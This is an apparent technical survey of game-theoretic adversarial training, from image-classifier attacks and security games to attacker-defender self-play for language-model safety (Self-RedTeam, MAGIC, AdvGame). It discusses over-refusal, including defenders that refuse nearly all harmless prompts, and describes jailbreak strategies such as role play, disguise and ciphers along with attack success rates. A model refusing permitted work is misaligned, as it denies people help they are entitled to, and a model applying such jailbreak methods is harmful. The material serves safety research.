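Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can bring about one of two outputs. In the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each, so it classifies the input correctly with a cross-entropy loss of −log 0.11 = 2.21. In the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so it misclassifies the input, but the loss is only −log 0.49 = 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the first output, even though the second would have caused an error.

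This can happen only with three or more classes. With two, the predicted label is wrong exactly when the model gives the correct class a probability below ½, so the attack with the highest cross-entropy causes an error whenever any attack can.

Robey and colleagues also give an example with an actual classifier, which assigns the input (*x*₁, *x*₂) the scores −*x*₂, −*x*₁ and *x*₁ for three classes. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class, and the attacker can move it by up to 0.8 in any direction. The highest cross-entropy the attacker can reach is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still correct. Moving the input diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier makes an error, but the cross-entropy is only 0.92. This can happen because cross-entropy depends on the scores of all three classes, while an error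 only requires one wrong class to score higher than the correct one.

They therefore give the two players different objectives:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big],\qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

Here *f*ⱼ is the network's score for class *j*, and *L* is still the cross-entropy. The expression in brackets is positive exactly when the wrong class *j* scores higher than the correct class *y*, so an attacker who finds its maximum finds an error if there is one.

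A low worst-case cross-entropy still implies few errors, because the true maximum is at least as large as the cross-entropy of any error the attacker could have caused. The bound is looser, at 2.21 instead of 0.71 in the ten-class example, but Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees" of robustness. Their objection is more serious when someone uses a cross-entropy attack to measure robustness, because every error the attack misses makes the network look more robust than it is.

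Their attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". One step of training with it goes like this:

1. For each wrong class, start a separate perturbation and take gradient steps that raise the score of that class relative to the correct one, staying within the budget.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest score difference.
3. Update the network to lower its cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

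With ten classes, this means nine attacks per image. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 of the pixel range. "Best" is the version that early stopping selects, and APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training | Version | No attack | 10-step PGD | 10-step BETA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | Best | 83.7 | 46.7 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
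| PGD, 10 steps | Last | 83.2 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | Best | 85.4 | 45.7 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| BETA, 10 steps | Last | 85.3 | 45.4 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | Best | 82.1 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| BETA, 20 steps | Last | 81.7 | 48.7 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

With early stopping and ten steps, PGD and BETA training produce about equally robust networks. By the end of training, the PGD network has lost several points to robust overfitting, while the BETA network has lost almost none. The size of the PGD network's drop is unclear, because its final version does better against APGD than against plain PGD, even though APGD is normally the stronger attack.

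Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong attack objective causes robust overfitting. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because BETA also runs nine times as many attacks on each image. PGD with nine restarts would have been a fairer comparison. Another test would be to train on a problem with two classes, where the two attack objectives agree. If the mismatch between them causes robust overfitting, the overfitting should disappear.

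BETA measures robustness well. On nine of the most robust public models for CIFAR-10, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and it ran about five times faster. But an older attack that also targets one wrong class at a time did at least as well on every model, so careful evaluators could already get estimates this good without BETA.

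### Costs that only one player bears

A defender loses money when it flags innocent users, and attackers spend effort without the defender gaining anything from it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a defender who can't tell which users are attackers. Ordinary users behave according to a fixed distribution. An attacker earns a reward that depends on the attack and keeps it even if caught, but then receives a fixed penalty. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms.

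For example, suppose a malicious app can defraud its users modestly, for a reward of 1, or aggressively, for a reward of 3, and loses 4 if the app store flags it. The store can flag apps that look aggressive, at an expected false-alarm cost of *F* for each malicious app, or flag nothing. The store's payoff comes first:

| | Modest fraud | Aggressive fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Flag aggressive apps | −1 − *F*, 1 | 1 − *F*, −1 |
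| Flag nothing | −1, 1 | −3, 3 |

The payoffs sum to −*F* in the top row, so the game isn't zero-sum. But adding *F* to both of the attacker's payoffs in that row makes it zero-sum without changing which fraud the attacker prefers. Neither player's best responses change, so the equilibria stay the same. In general, we can add a term to a player's payoff without changing the equilibria if the term depends only on the opponent's choice. The attacker's effort depends only on the attacker's choice, so we can add it to the defender's payoff. For instance, the penalty for moving inputs in Pinot and colleagues' game doesn't affect the defender's best responses, whether or not we include it in the defender's payoff.

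Games that pass this test still have interchangeable equilibria. At *F* = 1, the store flags aggressive apps half the time and the attacker is aggressive a quarter of the time. Doubling *F* doubles how often the attacker is aggressive but doesn't change the store's strategy. At *F* = 4, the attacker is always aggressive, and the store can flag aggressive apps with any probability from 0 to ½. The store earns −3 in all these equilibria, while the attacker earns anything from 1 to 3. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of their game, although the attacker's may not be.

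The worst-case guarantee holds only if the defender's own payoffs are unchanged. Adding false alarms to the attacker's payoff doesn't change them, but counting the attacker's effort as a gain for the defender does. A defender that relies on some attacks taking too much effort therefore has no protection against an attacker willing to make that effort.

Including ordinary users in the payoff also determines some of the defender's behaviour that a zero-sum game leaves open. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that if ordinary users sometimes do something that attackers never do in equilibrium, the defender never flags it, because flagging it would raise false alarms and catch no attackers. This is probably the model's most useful lesson for a developer worried about an undetermined defender, since the minimax criterion neglects ordinary use.

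With *n* possible kinds of behaviour there are 2ⁿ classifiers, but the defender can do just as well by randomizing among only *n* + 1 of them. Each of these flags every kind of behaviour that gives the attacker more than a certain level of reward.

Dritsoula and colleagues note that the model doesn't fit spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it, because the sender then loses the reward itself. The model also allows only one kind of strategic attacker.

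### A spam filter with a unique equilibrium

The spam game of Brückner and colleagues doesn't reduce to a zero-sum game in this way. They treat all senders, honest and dishonest, as one player who wants every message to get through. The filter is meant to let through only the legitimate ones, so the two players' goals match for legitimate mail and conflict for spam. The filter's objective also includes a penalty for large weights, and the sender's includes one for changing messages.

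At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and the strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex. For uniqueness, Brückner and colleagues need three more conditions:

- The two players' losses have the same curvature at every score.
- The product of the two penalty strengths is large enough. With the logistic loss and equally weighted messages, a product of at least 1 suffices.
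- Either both players weight each message equally, or the cost of changing one message doesn't depend on changes to the others.

Roughly, a strong penalty makes a player's best response change little when the opponent changes strategy, and two response curves that both change slowly can cross only once. The filter therefore needs a stronger penalty when the sender can change messages easily. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave an earlier set of conditions, but the later paper points out a flaw in the proof and replaces the theorem.

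Brückner and colleagues repeatedly ran their algorithms on samples of 400 emails, starting from random points. All runs reached the same equilibrium when the penalties met the condition or fell short of it by up to a factor of four. With still weaker penalties, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

They measured the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam, and is 1 for a perfect filter. On an email provider's messages, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 on unchanged mail and 0.912 when the sender played its equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium version scored 0.924 and 0.925, respectively. The test on attacked mail favours the equilibrium filter, since the attack comes from the same model. In a fairer test on real mail from later periods, the equilibrium version of logistic regression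 was significantly better than a filter trained against the worst-case deletion of words in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. The worst-case filter may have done worse because it was trained as if a partly cooperative sender were an enemy, but it was also trained only against deletions, while the equilibrium filter was trained against added words too.

### When the defender moves first

A spam filter's owner can keep its settings secret, but attackers can often study a deployed model before they act. When they do, the defender has already committed to a strategy, and the natural solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the first player commits to its best strategy knowing that the second will respond optimally. In the newsletter game, a provider that announces its setting would choose A and earn 2, so there is no longer a problem of selecting between equilibria.

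Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which commitment leads to a strategy that no Nash equilibrium contains. The defender chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The defender earns one point more from row a than from row b against either column, so the only Nash equilibrium is (a, c), where the defender earns 1. But a defender who commits to playing b slightly more than half the time makes d the attacker's better reply and earns almost 2.5. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the defender can earn exactly 2.5 by playing a and b with equal probability.

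With this tie-breaking rule, the defender does at least as well by committing as in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its equilibrium strategy. The best payoff from committing is also unique, even if several strategies achieve it.

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily find this solution. When the network's parameters θ change, the defender's loss changes for two reasons:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}.$$

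The second term accounts for the attacker's new response. If the attacker maximizes *L* itself, then by Danskin's theorem, the defender can ignore this term. BETA's attacker maximizes something else, but BETA's training step still holds the perturbation fixed. In the example of Korzhyk and colleagues, a defender who updates against a fixed attack always moves towards *a*, and ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of 2.5.

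In finite zero-sum games, minimax, Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide. Korzhyk and colleagues show that much of this carries over to security games, in which an attacker strikes one target and a defender has limited guards. Guarding a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but their payoffs need not be opposite. Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, then rescale the attacker's probabilities so that the defender ranks its strategies as before. The defender has the same equilibrium strategies in the resulting zero-sum game, so the original equilibria are interchangeable, as they are in zero-sum games.

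Every Stackelberg strategy in these games is also a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them. Police checkpoints at an airport satisfy this condition, but air marshals, who must fly complete tours, do not. If the guards are identical and each can protect any single target, the defender's strategy is unique unless the attacker's equilibrium payoff equals what it would get by attacking some guarded target.

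In this setting, a minimax strategy minimizes the attacker's best payoff, which does not necessarily maximize the defender's own worst payoff. Suppose a defender has one guard for three targets. The attacker earns 1 at any unguarded target, and the defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third. The Nash strategy guards each target equally often and holds the attacker to an average of 2/3, but the defender averages only 1/3 if the attacker always chooses the first target. Guarding the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 would guarantee the defender an average of 6/11.

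Nash and Stackelberg strategies can also differ when the attacker can strike several targets at once. In another of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, one guard faces two simultaneous attacks on three targets. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked while unguarded, and 10 if it is guarded. An attack on either of the other targets loses the defender 3 if the target is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. By visibly guarding the first target two-thirds of the time, the defender can divert both attacks to the others, for an expected loss of 5. If the attacker can't see the guard's strategy, guarding the first target only reduces the loss from an attack there by 1, so in equilibrium the defender leaves it unguarded and loses 12.5 on average.

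### More than two players

With three or more players, payoffs that sum to zero no longer guarantee a unique value. Suppose the newsletter game had a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The payoffs would sum to zero in every cell, but the provider would still earn 2 in one equilibrium and 1 in another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used a fictitious player like this to turn any general-sum game into a zero-sum game with one more player.

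Several attackers can cause a different problem. Suppose two attackers each choose one of two doors while a guard watches one, and they break in only if they choose the same door and the guard is at the other. The guard loses 1 from a break-in, and each attacker gains ½. If the attackers choose independently, the highest break-in rate they can ensure is ¼, because they pick the same door half the time and the guard may be there in half of those cases. But the guard can't guarantee a rate below ½, because both attackers might always choose the same door, and at least one door is unguarded half the time or more. If all three choose evenly at random, they are in equilibrium and the break-in rate is ¼, but the guard's strategy guarantees only that the rate won't exceed ½.

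If the attackers can coordinate, for example by sharing a coin toss, they act as one player, and the game again has a value, which is a break-in rate of ½. A developer who wants a guarantee against several attackers should therefore train against a single attacker that controls them all, even though this may overestimate what the attackers would achieve separately.

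## Language models trained against an attacker model

When the defender is a language model, the attacker is usually another language model or the defender itself in a second role. Three recent methods, Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame, train defenders this way. Each comes with a proof about the equilibrium of its game, so we can compare what the equilibrium determines with the defenders that training produced.

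### The training loop

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, one model plays both roles. A training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of seed requests, half of them harmful and half harmless.
2. In its attacker role, the model rewrites half of the seeds of each type. It disguises the intent of harmful requests and makes harmless ones look dangerous. The other seeds stay as they are.
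3. In its defender role, the model answers every prompt. It reasons privately before writing in either role, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.
4. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. These labels determine most of the reward.
5. Update the weights by reinforcement learning, so that high-reward outputs become more likely in both roles.

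Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the attacker learns by trial and error which rewrites work.

The defender earns rewards for giving safe answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the negative of these rewards, plus a reward for rewriting seed prompts faithfully, so that harmful ones stay harmful and harmless ones stay harmless. Both roles also earn a reward for following the required output format. A full run takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

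### The safety theorem

The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns the basic version of the game, without the extra rewards. The defender's score *r*(*x*, *y*) for giving reply *y* to prompt *x* is −1 if the reply is unsafe and at least 0 if it is safe, and a plain refusal scores 0. The proof that an equilibrium defender replies safely to every prompt has three steps:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt *x*₀.
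2. An attacker that always sends *x*₀ holds this defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1.
3. The defender could earn 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by deviating, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

The same result follows more directly from the minimax guarantee. The defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least 0. A minimax defender averages at least that value on every prompt, and therefore at least 0, so its safety doesn't depend on whether the attacker has reached equilibrium.

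Language models choose their replies at random, so the theorem covers them only in expectation, as *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose a defender answers a chemistry question unsafely 40% of the time and otherwise gives an excellent safe answer that scores 1, for an average score of 0.2. This defender can still be part of an equilibrium if the attacker always sends one other prompt, which the defender refuses and on which no reply scores above 0.

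### A defender that refuses everything

The theorem does not establish that the equilibrium defender is useful. Liu and colleagues do not state the following argument, but it follows from the theorem's assumptions. Suppose that for at least one prompt, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, no reply scores better than a refusal. Then no defender can score above 0 against an attacker that always sends this prompt. Refusing everything guarantees a score of 0, so the value of the game is 0, and a defender that refuses everything is a minimax defender.

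A useful defender can be minimax too:

| | Bomb request | Cake recipe request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only harmful requests | 0 | 1 |

The bomb request corresponds to a1 in the D1/D2 game, since both defenders do equally well against it. The theorem therefore guarantees that the defender is safe but does not determine how helpful it is. Refusing everything is weakly dominated, so a developer who discards weakly dominated strategies would reject it, but the equilibrium condition alone does not rule it out.

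The problem is smaller if every prompt has a reply that beats refusal. The defender sees the prompt before answering, so the value is the best score available on the hardest prompt:

$$v^*=\min_x\max_y\; r(x,y).$$

Suppose the best reply to the bomb request were a constructive redirection that scored 0.3, and every other prompt allowed a score of at least 0.3. Refusing everything would then no longer be minimax, but a minimax defender would still need to score only 0.3 on the cake recipe, even though a score of 1 was possible.

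Trained models can end up fairly close to blanket refusal. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which introduced AdvGame, reports tests of a defender from an earlier method by Wang and colleagues (2025) that also alternates between training an attacker and a defender. The defender gave harmful answers to only 0.1% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, but it answered only 11% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

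### What rules out blanket refusal

Liu and colleagues include harmless seeds specifically to prevent this outcome, and they penalize the defender for refusing harmless prompts. MAGIC uses the same two rewards with published sizes: 1 point for a safe answer and 0.5 for correctly deciding whether to refuse, with the signs reversed for mistakes. The payoffs then become:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
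|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuse only harmful prompts | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Blanket refusal now scores 0.5 in the worst case, so it is no longer minimax if some defender can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A minimax defender would then have to get the maximum score of 1.5 on every reply, which also removes the problem with averages.

The labels are yes or no, however, so a one-line answer and a thorough one earn the same reward. Defenders with similar safety results can therefore differ widely in the quality of their answers. Liu and colleagues used self-play to train Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with and without private reasoning. The defender trained with private reasoning gave harmful answers to 27% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 31% for the one trained without it, and both answered about 95% of the harmless prompts. But on AlpacaEval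 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, the defender trained with private reasoning had a win rate of 21%, compared with 38% for the other.

Two further measures keep answer quality from drifting. A KL penalty of strength 0.01 discourages the model from moving away from its initial checkpoint, which rarely refuses harmless questions. Liu and colleagues can also fine-tune the model during training on 30,000 examples of its original answers and reasoning. In the 14B model with private reasoning, this fine-tuning raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 21% to 38%, but it also raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27% to 37%. Both measures use the original model as a reference, so they help to select among defenders that score about equally in the game.

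### Constraints on a zero-sum core

The format and faithfulness rewards aren't part of the theorem's zero-sum payoff. Liu and colleagues reply that these rewards constrain which policies the players may use, while the safety and refusal rewards remain zero-sum. Hard constraints are impractical for neural networks, so training uses penalties instead. As the penalty weight grows, the solution approaches that of the constrained game, to which Liu and colleagues say the theorem applies "verbatim".

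This isn't quite right, because their constraints exclude both deviations used in the proof. The attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, so it can't always send *x*₀, and the defender must not refuse harmless queries, so it can't refuse everything. The proof can be repaired with smaller deviations, in which the attacker changes how it rewrites one seed and the defender replaces only its unsafe replies with permitted safe ones. The theorem then covers only prompts that the attacker is allowed to write for some seed.

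A simpler defence of the attacker's extra rewards is that they depend only on what the attacker writes, so they leave the game equivalent to a zero-sum one whatever their weight, as the false-alarm costs did in the app-store game. This defence doesn't cover the defender's own format reward, because an attacker might find prompts that make the defender break the format.

### One network or two

The definition of equilibrium assumes that each player can change its strategy alone. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share weights, so updating the attacker also changes the defender. Training could therefore settle at a point that is not an equilibrium, where one role would gain by changing alone.

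Liu and colleagues used a single network for both roles, partly to save memory and so that the model would find and correct its own blind spots. Sharing had a clear drawback for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. In its attacker role, it refused to write 25% of the attacks sampled during training, whereas the Qwen2.5 models refused about 0.1% or less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's general tendency to refuse. The defender still became safer than the original model.

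MAGIC and AdvGame both use separate attacker and defender networks so that the opposing objectives don't interfere with each other. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also makes the more basic objection that a model which writes harmful attacks on request is unsafe to deploy as a defender. This is a serious problem for Self-RedTeam, because a prompt that puts the model in its attacker role is itself an attack, and training rewards the model for complying. For this reason, Liu and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as a system prompt that blocks the attack template and a classifier that monitors the output.

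No published comparison isolates the effect of sharing weights between attacker and defender. The closest is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that also scores each answer separately but uses two networks. On Qwen2.5-7B, 22% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the AdvGame version, compared with 41% against Self-RedTeam. But the two methods also use different judges and give the attacker different rewards.

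### MAGIC and the best reply to every prompt

MAGIC first trains the attacker on 8,800 harmful requests rewritten using 20 strategies, such as role play, persuasion and ciphers, along with harmless requests rewritten to look suspicious. The two networks then take turns training for 15 steps each, starting with the defender, while the other is frozen.

Because the defender sees the prompt before it answers, Wen and colleagues require it to give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This requirement is subgame perfection applied to a two-move game. It rules out always refusing as a solution whenever a harmless prompt has an answer that scores higher than a refusal.

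The requirement also leads to a stronger safety theorem. A refusal scores at least 0 on any prompt, so the best possible score is at least 0. A best response uses only replies that achieve the best score, because giving a lower-scoring reply with any positive probability would reduce the average. Every reply the defender might give is therefore safe, even if it chooses among several at random.

This proof does not use the attacker. The theorem follows from the assumption that the defender already gives the best reply to every prompt, which is most of what a developer would want to establish. In training, the attacker searches for prompts for which this assumption is still false, and the defender learns only from the prompts it sees.

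Wen and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that the equilibrium is unique, or that some arbitrary rule breaks ties. Their safety proof doesn't need this assumption, because it holds however ties are broken. But a unique equilibrium is unrealistic with yes-or-no labels, because many replies tie. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines almost everything about the defender's behaviour except whether it refuses and whether its answers are safe.

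In practice, the starting model and the learning algorithm determine which of the tied defenders training produces. MAGIC uses no KL penalty and adds no fine-tuning data for the defender. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.2%, but Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. A reward that measures only safety and refusal does not penalize such a fall.

Wen and colleagues also trained the 7B defender on plain harmful requests, with no attacker. It gave harmful answers to 12.7% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC, but it answered only 50% of the harmless ones, compared with 97%. A defender trained against a frozen attacker had the same 12.7% rate of harmful answers and answered 92% of harmless prompts, but its AlpacaEval win rate was only 23.5%. On this benchmark, training the attacker made the defender more useful but not safer.

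### AdvGame's unique equilibrium

AdvGame is not zero-sum. Its defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by redirecting the user to safe, related information. If the attacker's reward were the exact negative of the defender's, the attacker would win whenever it made the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish neither complies with a request nor deflects it well. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that this makes the attacker's task too easy and that the resulting defender would not be robust.

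AdvGame instead swaps the two goals. The attacker earns its reward when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. It gets no reward for making the defender produce gibberish, so it has to make harmful requests look harmless or the reverse. This argument is plausible, but none of the paper's ablations restores the zero-sum reward to test it. An attacker that isn't rewarded for gibberish also won't reveal which prompts cause it, so the trained defender has no worst-case guarantee against that failure.

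For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender gives two replies to each prompt that keeps the seed's meaning. A judge model picks the better of each pair, and training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. Both players' objectives also include a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1 for moving away from their reference models.

These penalties make the equilibrium unique if the policies are tabular, meaning that the defender can set the probability of each reply to each prompt separately. Write *s* for the seed, including whether it is harmful, and π and ρ for the defender's and attacker's policies. Then

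$$\pi^*(y\mid s,x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_{\text{def}}(s,x,y)/\beta},\qquad \rho^*(x\mid s)\;\propto\;\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)\,e^{\bar R_{\text{att}}(s,x)/\beta},$$

where *R̄*att is the attacker's average reward when the defender replies according to π\*. The defender's solution doesn't depend on the attacker's at all, because the defender sees the prompt and can optimize its reply to each one separately. The attacker then has a single best policy against that defender.

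When two replies earn the same reward, the reference model alone determines their relative odds, however weak the penalty. When the rewards differ, they affect the odds far more than the reference model does. At β = 0.1, a one-point advantage multiplies a reply's odds by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. A developer who starts from a different reference model is therefore solving a game with a different equilibrium, even with the same judge and seeds.

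The uniqueness proof does not apply to the trained defender. The equilibrium defender knows the original seed, as the paper's appendix acknowledges, but the trained defender sees only the prompt. Suppose the attacker can reach the same chemistry question from a harmful seed and from a harmless one. The trained defender has to answer both cases in the same way, so its best policy depends on how often the attacker sends the question from each seed. Because of this dependence, the proof no longer rules out multiple equilibria.

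Uniqueness also doesn't extend to network weights, because the loss isn't convex in them.

The paper's ablations on Qwen2.5-7B show that the trained defender can depend heavily on training details. AdvGame normally generates its training examples with a moving average of recent networks, and 8.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeed against the resulting defender. The success rate rose to 49.5% when the latest network generated the examples instead, and to 16.6% when the attacker learned only the output format. Neither change affects the formula for the tabular defender, so the three defenders would have been the same if training had reached the equilibrium in each case.

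### Comparing the three methods

| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | One for both roles | Two, updated in turns | Two, updated together |
| Attacker's reward | Negative of the defender's, plus format and faithfulness | Negative of the defender's, plus format | Compliance on harmful seeds, deflection on harmless ones |
| Judge's output | Yes/no labels | Yes/no labels | Better of two outputs |
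| KL penalty | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Models trained | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B; Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B; Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B; Llama 3.1 8B |

All three papers report results for Qwen2.5-7B. In the table below, the attack columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded. HarmBench and DAN are two other collections of jailbreak prompts. "Harmless answered" is the percentage of harmless, jailbreak-like WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

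| Evaluation by | Defender | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 86.4 | 27.8 | 39.0 | 99.2 | 33.4 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 48.9 | 16.1 | 22.2 | 97.9 | 34.9 |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 70.1 | 36.3 | 32.7 | 99.2 | 33.7 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 23.7 | 32.3 | 98.0 | 34.3 |
| | MAGIC | 19.8 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 96.8 | 33.2 |
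| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | Original | 69.6 | 31.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 16.8 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 28.6 |
| | AdvGame | 8.5 | 4.7 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 27.6 |

The papers used different judges for these tests, so only rows from the same evaluation are comparable. MAGIC and AdvGame both produced much safer defenders than Self-RedTeam, but those defenders answered slightly fewer harmless prompts. In the two later evaluations, Self-RedTeam hardly helped against DAN prompts, although Liu and colleagues had reported a large improvement.

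These results do not show that the form of the game caused the gains. AdvGame had a budget of up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with a few hours on four for Self-RedTeam, and it used a much larger judge. Wen and colleagues used the same safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, for training and for most of the evaluation, which probably favours MAGIC. They also tested the 7B defenders on unmodified HarmBench requests with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap was smaller there, with attack success rates of 19.4% for Self-RedTeam and 13.4% for MAGIC.

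AdvGame's results were worse on Llama. The share of harmless jailbreak-like prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, and a variant with a different learning algorithm answered only 45.6%. The paper attributes this to a Llama attacker too weak to write many harmless prompts that looked convincingly like jailbreaks. If so, the problem is the same as with a minimax attacker that never plays a2 or a3, since the defender gets little or no feedback on prompts that its opponent rarely or never sends.

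### Do repeated runs produce the same defender?

Liu and colleagues compared eight Llama checkpoints trained with Self-RedTeam. On average, the checkpoints answered 80.6% (±7.1 percentage points) of harmless WildJailbreak prompts and gave harmful answers to 24.0% (±8.1) of harmful ones. Two of the checkpoints used the same random seed for choosing prompts, but one answered 80.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 26.2% of harmful ones, while the other's rates were 84.4% and 33.2%. In the attacker role, the first had begun to refuse requests for attacks, while the second wrote all of them.

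The AdvGame experiments come closer to an independent replication, because they include a Llama defender trained with the public Self-RedTeam code. It answered 72.8% of the harmless prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for theirs. A difference between the judges is unlikely to explain the gap, because both papers measured between 98% and 99% for the original Llama model. But the replication may have used different settings, since its scores are closer to those Liu and colleagues report for training without the extra fine-tuning data.

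The most careful measurements concern ordinary safety training, without an attacker. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small language models of one billion parameters, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then sampled 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models, and recorded how often each prompt got something other than a refusal.

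Corrected for sampling noise, the results of two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 across prompts, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. The order of examples in safety training therefore had little effect on which prompts broke a model, while the pretraining run had a large one. The pattern was similar at two smaller model sizes and with different safety data.

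A correlation of 0.984 still leaves some differences that an attacker would notice. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked on each model. The best template for one model was also the best for its closest relative in only 67% of pairs, and in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

Fixing the random seed did not make pretraining repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, data and starting weights. After safety training, the models from these runs were barely more alike than models from runs with different seeds. The two new runs differed from each other only through small variations in how GPUs carry out parallel calculations. A training algorithm that is deterministic in theory can therefore produce noticeably different defenders.

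These results are reassuring for a developer who repeats only the safety training, because the starting model largely determines which prompts will get past the trained one. This fits the theory, in which a starting point or reference model determines whatever the payoff leaves undetermined. But the results may not carry over to training against an attacker. Chang and colleagues' models all saw the same examples in different orders, whereas an attacker that happens to discover role play early will give the defender different examples from one that discovers ciphers. The spread among Liu and colleagues' checkpoints suggests that these differences could matter. Nobody seems to have run Chang and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt comparison on defenders from repeated runs of attacker–defender training.

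## How far trained defenders are from minimax play

The choice among minimax strategies matters only if training produces a defender that is close to minimax. If it doesn't, two training runs can end with different worst-case guarantees, and the developer's first problem is to improve them. We therefore need to know how exploitable trained defenders are.

### Estimating exploitability with a trained attacker

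A computer can measure exploitability exactly if the game is small enough for it to go through every decision point. Go is far too large for this, but *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) does it for five games with up to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. One of them is phantom tic-tac-toe, in which the players can't see each other's marks.

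In larger games, researchers freeze the defender and train an attacker against it. The attacker faces an ordinary single-player problem, so standard reinforcement learning applies. If the defender averages *u* against the trained attacker, its exploitability is at least *v*\* − *u*, because a true best response would hold the defender to *u* or less. This lower bound underestimates exploitability when the attacker is poor.

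*Approximate exploitability* tested how tight the bound is in two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. Neural-network attackers found 86% to 97% of the true exploitability. In a larger poker game, the method found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, but only 69% for a player who always calls. A simpler search built on poker knowledge found 65% and 99%, respectively. It is therefore safer to try several attackers and keep the defender's worst result.

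An attacker can also fail completely against a weak defender. The same method beat an early version of a self-play chess program but not later versions, even though the program's network without search still lost to the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard engine. The attacker probably failed because it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. Failing to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

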